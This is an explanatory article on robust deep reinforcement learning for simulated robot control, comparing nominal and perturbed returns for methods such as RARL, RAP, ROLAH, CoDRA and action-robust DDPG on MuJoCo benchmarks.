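# Nominal and perturbed return of robust deep reinforcement learning on continuous-control benchmarks

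## What do nominal and perturbed return measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a *policy*, by trial and error. The policy takes in a description of the situation (the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, for instance), picks an action (a torque for each motor) and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of these rewards, called the return. For robots, most of this happens in a simulator, because real machines are slow, expensive and easy to break. No simulator matches reality exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, the real torso heavier or the sensors noisier. Robust reinforcement learning tries to produce policies that keep working despite such mismatches. These policies may perform worse in the original simulator, and whether an experiment shows this depends on which return the researchers measured.

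### Episodes, tasks and algorithms

An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the robot reaches a terminal state (in several tasks, falling over) or a time limit, typically 1,000 steps. The *return* is the total reward over the episode. Researchers average it over several episodes and over several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different returns. Training usually maximizes a discounted return, in which a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>. At the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Results tables normally report the undiscounted sum.

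Most of the tasks come from MuJoCo ("multi-joint dynamics with contact"), a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move, collide and push off the ground. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust training, describes six of them. For each task, it lists physical parameters to vary, with their values in the unmodified task (the reference values) and test ranges. The table gives one parameter per task.

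| Task | Robot and goal | Action / observation dimensions | Parameter: reference value, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | two-dimensional runner; run forward fast | 6 / 17 | friction: 0.4, 0.1–4.0 |
| Hopper | one leg, two-dimensional; hop forward | 3 / 11 | torso mass: 3.53, 0.1–3.0 |
| Walker2d | two legs, two-dimensional; walk forward | 6 / 17 | friction: 0.7, 0.1–4.0 |
| Ant | four legs, three-dimensional; move forward | 8 / 27 | torso mass: 0.33, 0.1–3.0 |
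| HumanoidStandup | humanoid lying on the ground; stand up and stay up | 17 / 376 | torso mass: 8.32, 0.1–16.0 |
| InvertedPendulum | pole on a cart; keep it balanced | 1 / 4 | pole mass: 4.90, 1.0–31.0 |

Five general-purpose algorithms recur in the experiments, either alone or as the base of a robust method:

- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) improves the policy in small steps, with a cap on how far each step may shift its action probabilities.
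- PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets a similar effect more cheaply, by clipping the training objective so that large shifts bring no extra gain.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a second network, the critic, to predict return from a state and an action, and moves the policy towards actions with high predictions.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds safeguards against overoptimistic critics, chiefly a second critic and the use of the lower of the two predictions.
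- SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions, the entropy term.

*Standard training* means running such an algorithm on the *nominal task* alone, which is the benchmark with its default physics and no disturbance. *Nominal return* is the return a policy collects on that task, called natural return in papers on attacks against sensors. SAC is a slightly awkward baseline because its entropy term already gives some robustness to small changes around the training task, as Eysenbach and Levine showed in 2022. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses SAC partly for this reason (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of such a task).

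### What a perturbation changes

*Perturbed return* is the total reward per episode when one of four aspects of the task differs from its default.

A perturbation can change **physical parameters** such as masses, friction or limb lengths. The policy still observes the true state and the motors still apply the torques it chooses, but the body responds differently.

A perturbation can be an **external force** on the robot. For example, one RRLS setting applies horizontal and vertical forces between −3 and 3 to Hopper's foot. This follows RARL, a method that trains the policy against an adversary that learns to apply such forces.

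**Action perturbations** change the command between the policy and the motors. RRLS replaces the policy's action *a* with the mixture α*a* + (1 − α)*ā*, where *ā* comes from an *adversary*, a learned or computed opponent that chooses disturbances to lower the return. At α = 0.9, the adversary supplies a tenth of the command.

**Observations.** These perturbations change only the sensor readings, leaving the physics and commands as they were. The reward still depends on the true state, so a hopper that is tipping over will fall even if its sensors register it as upright. As Zouitine and colleagues point out, the difficulty here comes from acting on bad information rather than from worst-case physics.

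*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, puts all of these, along with corruption of the learner's reward signal, into one framework. It has separate protocols for disturbances present in both training and testing and for disturbances that appear only at test time. In its HalfCheetah experiments, standard algorithms lost return quickly as Gaussian noise in the states or actions grew, and they lost more when they had trained without noise. A perturbed return is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what disturbances the policy faced in training.

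### Three objectives

Write ω for the physical parameters, ω₀ for their reference values, and *J*(π, ω) for the expected return of policy π under parameters ω. The *uncertainty set* Ω is the range of parameters that the policy is meant to withstand. Standard training looks only at the reference point:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, \omega_0)$$

*Domain randomization* maximizes the mean over the set, usually with equal weight everywhere:

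$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\Omega)} \big[ J(\pi, \omega) \big]$$

In practice this takes little more than drawing new parameters at the start of each episode and otherwise running a standard algorithm. The resulting policy can still fail badly in some corner of the set, if failing there frees it to do better elsewhere. Worst-case training rules out that bargain by maximizing the minimum:

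$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\omega \in \Omega} \; J(\pi, \omega)$$

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) pursues this last objective with M2TD3, a worst-case version of TD3. The choice between the two robust objectives depends on how serious a failure would be. If an aircraft controller has to cope with different loads and weather, a good average return does little to make up for a crash in one configuration.

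Researchers can't compute the mean or minimum return over a continuous range of parameters exactly, so they test a grid of values. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) divide each of three parameters into ten segments, which gives 1,000 combinations, and run five episodes at each. The mean over the grid is the *average return*, and the lowest value is the *worst-case return*. Returns may be even lower between the grid points.

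Neither robust objective gives nominal return special weight. The mean averages over infinitely many points, of which the reference point ω₀ is one, and the minimum depends on ω₀ only if it is the worst point. By definition, no policy can have a higher nominal return than one that maximizes *J*(π, ω₀). If robust training achieves a higher nominal return than standard training, by more than the noise between runs, then standard training did not find the best available policy.

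### Fixed for an episode, or chosen at every step

The minimum above ranges over parameters that stay fixed for a whole episode. Tanabe and colleagues give two cases where this is the right model. The first is a single controller for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. The second is an arm that ages too slowly to change noticeably within an episode.

Many robust algorithms nevertheless train against an adversary that chooses again at every step. In a 2005 paper on robust dynamic programming, Garud Iyengar distinguished this *dynamic* model from the *static* model, in which the adversary's choice is fixed. The dynamic model can allow odd changes, as in Zouitine and colleagues' pendulum example, where the adversary may pick a mass and rod length at one instant that have nothing to do with those an instant earlier.

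An adversary that chooses a disturbance at every step can do at least as much damage as any fixed disturbance, because it can always repeat its last choice. Iyengar accordingly notes that the dynamic value is a lower bound on the static one. The extra damage comes from timing. Suppose a hopping robot faces a floor of unknown friction. If the friction is fixed, the robot can settle into a gait that suits it. A step-by-step adversary can make the floor slick just as the foot pushes off and sticky just as it lands. A policy that guards against this must be more cautious than any real floor requires, and Zouitine and colleagues describe the resulting policies as "very conservative".

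Iyengar proved that the two models give the same value to any stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary can set the physics independently for every combination of state and action. A fixed choice can then already make the ground slick when the robot pushes off and sticky when it lands, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the physics at each step. The MuJoCo parameter sets are not rectangular, as Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiments, because a torso has the same mass in every state. On these benchmarks, an adversary that changes the physics at each step can therefore be strictly harsher than one that fixes it.

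All this assumes that both adversaries have the same reach. In their time-constrained experiments, Zouitine and colleagues let the adversary move the parameters at every step, but only by a distance of 0.001, with each parameter's range scaled to run from 0 to 1. Policies trained with standard TD3 still averaged 2,259 on Ant against this adversary, compared with −124 at the worst fixed grid point. Presumably an adversary this slow cannot reach the worst parameter values in time to do much harm. Return also depends on how often the disturbance occurs. When Gu and colleagues corrupted the observations of a PPO policy on Ant, return dropped more with an attack every 100 steps than with one every 500.

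### The nominal cost

The *nominal cost* of robust training is the nominal return that it gives up, as a share of what standard training achieves:

$$\text{nominal cost} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{standard}}, \omega_0) - J(\pi_{\text{robust}}, \omega_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{standard}}, \omega_0)}$$

The share is negative when the robust policy has the higher return. A share is more useful than a difference in points because the scale of returns varies widely between tasks. Returns reach around 100,000 on HumanoidStandup but a few thousand at most on Hopper.

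Here is a constructed example, with invented numbers. Two policies for the same robot face three levels of friction.

| Policy | Nominal friction | Moderate friction | Extreme friction | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 2,833 | 500 |
| Robust | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 3,000 |

The robust policy's nominal return is (5,000 − 4,000) / 5,000, or 20%, lower, but its average return is higher and its worst-case return is six times as high. A reader who saw only the last two columns would conclude that the robust policy is better overall and miss the loss in nominal return.

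The average and worst-case columns are not enough to estimate the robust policy's loss in nominal return. If its nominal return were 4,800 and its two perturbed returns were both 3,000, its average would still be 3,600 and its worst case 3,000, but the loss in nominal return would be 4%. A policy with a nominal return of 3,000 and perturbed returns of 4,800 and 3,000 has the same average and worst case, but its loss is 40%.

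The average also depends on which conditions the experimenters put in the grid. In the example, each level of friction counts for a third. If the nominal level counted for more than about 62% and the other two split the rest evenly, the standard policy would have the higher average. The real grids give much less weight to conditions near the nominal one. In RRLS, Ant's reference torso mass is about 8% of the way up its range, and the reference masses of the two front leg segments that vary are within 2% of the bottom of theirs. Nearly all of the 1,000 test robots are therefore much heavier than the nominal one, so a policy's return on the nominal Ant has little effect on its average.

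If the reference parameters lie inside the uncertainty set, a policy's nominal return cannot be lower than its true worst-case return. In the example, this means the robust policy's nominal return is at most 40% below the standard policy's, but that bound is loose, and calculating it already requires the standard policy's nominal return. The bound can fail for Hopper, because its reference torso mass is 3.53 and the range in RRLS stops at 3.0, so the nominal task is outside the uncertainty set in the versions that vary torso mass. Neither average nor worst-case return is enough to determine how much nominal return the robust policy loses. Someone has to run both policies on the unmodified task and publish both returns.

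## Does training against a disturbing force lower return on the undisturbed task?

Training against a disturbing force mostly did not lower return on the undisturbed task in the experiments that introduced the method. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against an adversary that pushes on the robot's body, then measured their nominal return without it. Their best policies beat the best standard ones by 7% and 8% on two tasks, lost by about 1% on two more and tied on a fifth. Later experiments with the same kind of forces gave more mixed results. In one, an adversarially trained walker earned only half the return that standard training achieved without disturbance.

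### How RARL works

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) borrows the idea from control theory that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor grips harder than the simulated one, the robot's foot moves as if something were pushing it backwards. A policy that copes with every push up to some strength should therefore cope with many simulator errors, without anyone having to list them in advance. There are too many possible sequences of pushes to cover by random sampling, so RARL trains a second network, the adversary, to find damaging ones.

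The two networks play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At each time step, both observe the state of the robot. The policy π chooses motor torques *a* and the adversary ν chooses forces *w*. The simulator applies both and computes the usual reward *r*, which goes to the policy, while the adversary receives −*r*. The policy's objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(s_t), \; w_t \sim \nu(s_t)$$

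Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary can push in each task. The forces it learns are easy to interpret. In InvertedPendulum, when the cart is stationary and the pole is already tilting, the adversary pushes the pole further the same way. When the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go faster to stay under the pole and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down. In Hopper, the adversary pushes against the motion while the foot is in the air. Once the foot lands, the adversary pushes upwards, which reduces friction.

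Training alternates between the two players:

1. Start with random networks for both.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes and update the policy *N*<sub>μ</sub> times to raise its return.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run more episodes and update the adversary *N*<sub>ν</sub> times to lower that return.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until training converges.

The adversary has to keep learning because a policy that trains against a fixed one can overfit to its particular pushes.

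The severity of RARL training depends on one setting, the largest force the adversary may apply. When this limit is zero, RARL reduces to standard training. Pinto and colleagues compare the limit to a percentile, because a stronger adversary concentrates training more on the worst episodes the policy could meet, but they give no formula for converting one into the other. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can prevent the policy from ever doing the task. Any loss of nominal return measured for RARL therefore applies only to the force limit used.

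### What the 2017 experiments found

Pinto and colleagues trained both RARL players with TRPO and compared RARL with TRPO alone. With each method, they trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, for 500 iterations (100 on InvertedPendulum). They used four of the tasks described earlier and Swimmer, in which a three-link robot moves forward through a viscous fluid. The table gives the undisturbed return of the best policy from each method, with its standard deviation, and the nominal cost calculated from the two returns.

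| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Standard training | RARL | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 | −7% |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 | −8% |
| Hopper | foot | 3,614 ± 2.16 | 3,590 ± 7.4 | +1% |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | +1% |
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 0% |

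InvertedPendulum is too easy to distinguish the two methods, since both reach the maximum return. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the gains mean that TRPO alone had not found the best available policy, even in 50 attempts. The standard deviations measure how much one policy's return varied between episodes. They don't measure how much the best of 50 would change if someone trained another 50, and one lucky run can determine that result.

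Pinto and colleagues also plotted the mean return over all 50 seeds during training. RARL leads on all four of the harder tasks, including Hopper and Swimmer, where its best policy was slightly worse. Both results could hold if RARL mainly makes bad runs rarer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that standard training on Hopper reached 3,614 in 35 of 50 runs and got stuck at 500 in the rest, while RARL reached 3,590 in 45 runs and got stuck at 500 in five. The mean would be about 2,680 for standard training and 3,281 for RARL. RARL's nominal return would then be about 1% lower than standard training's when measured on the best policies, but 22% higher when measured on the means.

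Something like this probably happened. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk, and their Hopper curves vary much less between seeds for RARL than for TRPO. The relevant comparison depends on how the policy will be chosen. RARL may help a lot on the nominal Hopper task if someone can do only one run, but it gives no gain to someone who does 50 runs and keeps the best.

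The paper's abstract claims that RARL outperforms the baseline even without the adversary. This fairly describes the mean curves, but for the best policies it holds on only two of five tasks. The comparison may also favor RARL, because each RARL iteration contains *N*<sub>μ</sub> policy updates in addition to the adversary's updates. If *N*<sub>μ</sub> is above 1, 500 iterations of RARL update the policy more times than 500 iterations of TRPO.

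### Why alternating updates can diverge

RARL's training procedure has a flaw that could lower nominal return even where robustness itself costs nothing. Tanabe and colleagues demonstrate it with a function of two numbers:

$$f(x, y) = y^2 - x^2 + \alpha x y$$

The policy picks *x* to make *f* large, and the adversary picks *y* to make it small. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. In its idealized form, RARL moves each player all the way to its best reply while the other is held fixed. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best replies, which are *x* = (α/2)*y* for the policy and *y* = −(α/2)*x* for the adversary.

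In this example, α = 3 and the adversary starts at *y* = 1. If *y* is a force, *f*(*x*, 0) = −*x*² is the policy's return with no disturbance, which the table includes.

| Round | Adversary's current *y* | Policy's reply *x* | Return against that *y* | Return with *y* = 0 | Adversary's next *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −3.375 | 16.45 | −11.39 | 5.06 |
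| 3 | 5.06 | 7.59 | 83.29 | −57.67 | −11.39 |

Each round flips the sign of the force and makes it 2.25 times as large. The policy seems to keep improving against the adversary it has just trained on, while its undisturbed return falls sharply. At the solution, *x* = 0, the undisturbed return would be 0, the highest possible, so the whole loss in this example comes from the training procedure. The same procedure converges with α = 1, cycles forever with α = 2, and diverges above 2.

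If both players instead move simultaneously by a tenth of their gradient, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 15% per step, even with α = 3. M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues' method, takes simultaneous gradient steps for this reason. In this example, step sizes above about 0.31 still cause divergence.

In practice, RARL never reaches an exact best reply, because each phase has a limited number of TRPO updates. Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping each phase early reduces the problem. They see another problem in RARL's value estimates, which do not take the adversary's choice as an input, so the environment seems to each player to keep changing for no visible reason. They blame RARL's optimization strategy for its poor results in their re-test, where the adversary set physical parameters instead of forces.

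The instability also appears in linear-quadratic problems, which are simple enough for full mathematical analysis. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) found that greedily alternating the two players' updates "can easily destabilize the system", so that the state grows instead of settling.

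In an invented example whose state is a single number, the controller removes 50% of the state at each step and the adversary adds 20% back, so 70% remains and the state shrinks toward zero. If the adversary then trains against this fixed controller and learns to add back 80%, the state grows by 30% per step and is about 190 times its original size after 20 steps. Such episodes are of little use for the controller's next update.

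Zhang and colleagues proposed other update schemes for the linear-quadratic case and proved stability guarantees for them. One is a double loop, which runs a series of updates for one player inside each update of the other and keeps the controller stabilizing throughout training. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, liked the result but objected that linear dynamics are rare in practice. The dynamics of a hopping robot are far from linear because its foot keeps hitting the ground, so the guarantees do not cover the MuJoCo tasks.

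### Training against several adversaries

Even when training converges, training against a single adversary can cause a policy to learn behavior that lowers its return on the undisturbed task. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is deterministic, the wind always blows the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to push against it. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may become unstable.

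Adding Gaussian noise to a mean force, the usual kind of randomness, doesn't solve this. The robot can still rely on the wind's direction if the noise is small, and the gusts cancel out on average if it is large. In both cases, the robot doesn't learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), trains several adversaries at once and draws one at random for each episode. The policy learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it was drawn. For example, if the policy starts to lean against a north wind, an adversary that blows from the south does more damage, and training makes it blow from the south even more. The objective doesn't force the adversaries to differ, so RAP relies on their different random starting weights.

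Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies with PPO on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. They found that training against a single adversary did not consistently improve robustness, and that new adversaries could exploit the resulting policies. Training against a population of adversaries improved robustness on all three tasks. The adversaries altered the policy's actions rather than applying forces to the body.

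Tuning gave little weight to nominal return. Hyperparameters were chosen by mean return on validation tasks with altered mass and friction. For HalfCheetah and Ant, friction in those tasks ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the default, so the validation tasks did not include the nominal one.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measured undisturbed return for standard training, RARL, RAP and its own method, ROLAH. Like RAP, ROLAH keeps a group of adversaries, but it trains the policy against only the *k* members that currently reduce its return the most, and updates only those *k*. Setting *k* to 1 gives worst-case training, while setting it to the size of the whole group trains the policy to maximize its average return over all the adversaries, as in RAP.

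Dong and colleagues prove that using more adversaries in worst-case training leaves the solution unchanged. The extra adversaries can only help the algorithm find it, for example when a single adversary would get stuck in a poor local optimum. Raising *k* changes the problem, because it reduces the influence on the policy of an extreme adversary that corresponds to nothing in the real world.

The experiments used TRPO and the pushes from the 2017 experiments, including for RAP. The table gives normalized returns with no disturbance and, in brackets, how much training against the disturbing force lowered them. The bracketed figures assume that the normalization divides each task's returns by a constant.

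| Task | Standard training | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 | 0.79 (−1%) | 0.84 (−8%) | 0.95 (−22%) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 | 0.72 (+6%) | 0.76 (+1%) | 0.87 (−13%) |
| Walker2d | 0.85 | 0.84 (+1%) | 0.43 (+49%) | 0.84 (+1%) |

Dong and colleagues write that learning with adversaries improves on the baseline even when test conditions match training, and they cite Pinto and colleagues for the same observation. Their results support this for all three methods on Hopper, but only for ROLAH on HalfCheetah and for none on Walker2d. RARL's return on HalfCheetah is 6% below the baseline, whereas the 2017 result was 7% above it with the same base algorithm and the same forces.

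The 49% loss is by far the largest in these experiments. RAP's return on Walker2d was 0.43 undisturbed and only slightly lower, 0.34, against the worst adversary that Dong and colleagues could train. Since both returns are low, the policy probably never learned to walk properly, rather than giving up speed for safety. The result is not a fair test of RAP in general, because Dong and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own method, with a different base algorithm and a different type of adversary from the original.

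The differences on Walker2d are too small to interpret, because the reported spread is ±0.27 for standard training and ±0.44 for ROLAH. On Hopper the spreads are suspiciously small, down to ±0 for RAP. Ten independent training runs are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the spreads may instead measure variation between test episodes. If so, they are little help in predicting whether a new training run would repeat the result.

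ROLAH's results are still the best evidence here that robustness to forces need not lower nominal return. On Hopper, it had the highest return both with no disturbance and against the worst adversary, where it scored 0.84, compared with 0.42 for standard training. On Walker2d, it scored 0.68 against the worst adversary, compared with 0.36 for standard training, with nearly the same undisturbed return. However, performance depends heavily on the details of training. When Dong and colleagues updated every adversary on Hopper instead of only the worst *k*, the policy did much worse, even against the worst member of the group it had trained with.

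### Making the adversary pay for its force

Another remedy keeps a single adversary but penalizes it for pushing hard. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, call their method MMDDPG (minimax deep deterministic policy gradient). It builds on DDPG and follows the convention of control theory, in which the policy minimizes a cost *c*, a penalty that accumulates over the episode, instead of maximizing a return. (This cost is unrelated to the nominal cost defined earlier.) The policy minimizes, and the adversary maximizes, the ratio

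$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\right]}$$

The objective is the ratio of the discounted cost to the discounted sum of squared forces. If the adversary doubles every force, the denominator quadruples, so the ratio rises only if the cost more than quadruples. RARL's objective rewards the adversary for any increase in cost, with no penalty for using more force up to the force limit. The algorithm uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is a difference of two logarithms, so the policy's update points in the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training and differs only in size. The new objective therefore affects the policy almost entirely by changing the adversary it trains against.

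The ratio also has a weakness when the forces are small. Lee and Lee assume that *J*₁ is positive for every pair of policies, including those where the adversary barely pushes. As the forces shrink towards zero, the denominator vanishes and the ratio grows without limit, so an adversary can score well by doing almost nothing. H-infinity control, the classical problem that inspired the ratio, normally avoids this by starting the system at rest, so that zero force means zero cost. If the forces chosen by MMDDPG's adversary did shrink to almost nothing during training, the policy would face little more than the random exploration noise that the algorithm adds to them. Training would then be close to standard training with random pushes, which should be good for performance on the undisturbed task but does less to prepare a policy for a capable opponent.

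Lee and Lee first tested MMDDPG on Reacher, in which a two-joint arm must touch a target, and Pusher, in which an arm pushes a cylinder to a goal. They trained each method with ten seeds and applied random forces or altered the joints' gearing and damping. RARL performed about as well as MMDDPG on Reacher but had higher and more variable costs on Pusher, which Lee and Lee attribute to overly aggressive adversaries.

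A later version of the paper, which renames the method CoDRA, also covers the undisturbed task. It uses 20 seeds and compares CoDRA with the best of the other methods tested, which include plain DDPG, on two balancing tasks. One of these, InvertedDoublePendulum, has two linked poles on the cart instead of one. CoDRA's mean undisturbed cost on it was 0.08, while the lowest among the other methods was 0.91, from a variant of DDPG. The difference is about four times its standard error. Plain DDPG did no better than that variant, so CoDRA outperformed standard training on this task even without a disturbance.

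On InvertedPendulum the order was reversed. RARL was the best rival with a cost of 0.59, while CoDRA's was 1.91. This gap is 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. Because the cost is never negative, CoDRA's standard deviation of 3.92, twice its mean, suggests many good runs and a few bad ones. If RARL had the lowest undisturbed cost of the rivals, it did at least as well as plain DDPG, which is mildly favourable to RARL as a method. However, the RARL that Lee and Lee describe runs on DDPG and updates both players at every step, so this result is not evidence about the alternating scheme of 2017.

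CoDRA's lead on InvertedDoublePendulum is widest with no disturbance and shrinks as the test forces grow. The best rival's cost is about 11 times CoDRA's at zero force, four times at force level 2, twice at level 4 and 1.1 times at level 6. An adversary that applied only weak forces during training would produce this pattern, but any method might lose its lead once the forces are too strong for any policy to handle.

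## What happens when the adversary interferes with the agent's own actions?

An adversary can also alter the commands that the policy sends to the robot's motors, so experimenters don't have to choose where forces act or which masses vary. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained policies against two such adversaries. In most of their tasks, these policies had higher nominal return than standard DDPG policies. Later methods kept the altered actions but changed how the policy and the adversary learn, and their results suggest that the adversary may not account for all of the gain in nominal return.

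### Replacing an action or blending it

In the first model, the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), the policy π keeps full control at most time steps and loses it completely at the others. With probability α, the robot carries out an action from the adversary π̄ instead:

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

In the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary interferes at every step but only partly. The robot carries out a blend of the policy's action *a* and the adversary's action *ā*:

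$$a^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

The policy maximizes, and the adversary minimizes, the expected discounted return of the combined behavior. At α = 0, both models reduce to standard training. (RRLS uses the same blend, but there α is the policy's share rather than the adversary's.)

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the policy chooses 0.6, the adversary chooses −1 and α is 0.1. In PR-MDP, the motor receives 0.6 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In NR-MDP, it receives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44 every time. The average command is 0.44 in both cases, but the disturbance in PR-MDP resembles an occasional shove, while in NR-MDP it resembles a steady drag, such as extra weight.

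The difference between NR-MDP and PR-MDP affects how much nominal return is lost to robustness. In an invented task with a single decision, the reward equals the command up to 0.85 and drops to zero above that, because the robot falls. Standard training chooses 0.85. In NR-MDP, an adversary that plays 1 would turn this into 0.865 and make the robot fall, so the best fixed command is only 0.833. With no interference, that command earns 0.833, about 2% less than standard training. In PR-MDP, the best command is still 0.85, because a lower command doesn't help when the adversary has taken over completely.

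PR-MDP training can still make a policy cautious when a task involves several decisions. Tessler and colleagues prove that a PR-MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus future value in each state. The adversary influences this choice only by lowering the value of states where one bad action would be disastrous. A walking robot might therefore keep away from a ledge, even if that means walking more slowly.

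PR-MDP is also a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, as described earlier. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the adversary has control with probability at most α, it can change the probability of any next state by at most α.

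The best NR-MDP policy may have to be random. Tessler and colleagues show this with a reward of *a*² for actions between −1 and 1. At α = 0.1, a policy that always plays 1 meets an adversary that always plays −1, so the blended action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. A policy that plays 1 or −1 with equal probability gives the adversary no consistent direction to oppose, so the adversary's best reply is 0. The blended action is then ±0.9 and the reward is 0.81. Both policies earn 1 without interference, so randomizing does not reduce nominal reward in this case. DDPG cannot find the better policy because its policies are deterministic.

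### Results with DDPG

Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG to both models and called the result AR-DDPG (action-robust DDPG). It adds an adversary network and trains the critic to predict the return that the agent and adversary produce together. The adversary learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts a low return.

They tuned the method on Hopper, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of policy updates to adversary updates, and three types of exploration noise. They judged these settings by performance on masses not included in training. They chose α = 0.1 for both models, with ten policy updates per adversary update for PR-MDP and one for NR-MDP, and used these settings unchanged on the other tasks.

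The main tests changed the robot's mass and, with some probability, replaced the policy's action with a random one. In most tasks, PR-MDP and NR-MDP training both beat DDPG, with and without these disturbances. PR-MDP did better than NR-MDP on Hopper, but the order varied between tasks. PR-MDP worked best on Hopper with α between 0.1 and 0.15. NR-MDP's performance showed no clear relation to α and could change radically with slight changes in its settings.

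On InvertedPendulum, PR-MDP did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which came from Hopper, may not suit a different task, and that an adversary with too much control can stop the policy from ever learning to balance the pole. If either explanation is right, training failed at one value of α, and the result doesn't prove that a balancing policy must give up return to be robust.

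The gains on the other tasks are fairly weak evidence that robust training need not lower nominal return. Tessler and colleagues present the main results as curves rather than tables, so the direction of the gains is clearer than their size. On Hopper, they chose from many more settings for the robust methods than for DDPG, where the only reported choice was the type of exploration noise. That advantage doesn't extend to the tasks where they did no further tuning. A more general problem is that DDPG lacks TD3's safeguards, so beating it on the nominal task doesn't show that an adversary would improve a stronger algorithm.

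Tessler and colleagues also examined where the gains came from. They first let the policy act alone during data collection while the updates still assumed an adversary. NR-MDP kept most of its improvement, and including the adversary in data collection made it only slightly more stable. PR-MDP needed both the robust updates and the adversary's actions. When they then gave the adversary more updates than the policy, performance fell. In theory, PR-MDP has the same solution whichever player moves first. However, because the total number of training steps was fixed, the policy received fewer updates, so the drop may reflect too little training rather than too much caution.

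### Distributions over policies

AR-DDPG looks for one policy and one adversary such that neither can gain by changing alone, a pair known as a pure Nash equilibrium. Such a pair may not exist, and gradient methods can get stuck even when it does. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, demonstrate the second problem with

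$$f(\theta, \omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

where the policy sets θ to raise *f* and the adversary sets ω to lower it. The solution is θ = ω = 0, with a value of 0. But both gradients also vanish wherever θω = 0.5. If the players start at θ = ω = 1 and follow their gradients in tiny steps, they stop at about θ = 1.37 and ω = 0.37, where *f* is −0.25. The policy could get 0 by moving to θ = 0, but its gradient gives no hint of this.

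Kamalaruban and colleagues replace the single policy and adversary with probability distributions *p* and *q* over their network parameters:

$$\max_p \min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}\big[J(\theta, \omega)\big]$$

A solution to this problem is a mixed Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm, MixedNE-LD, doesn't store the distributions. It samples from them approximately with Langevin dynamics, which means adding Gaussian noise ξ to each gradient step. For the policy, the step is

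$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta, \omega) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi$$

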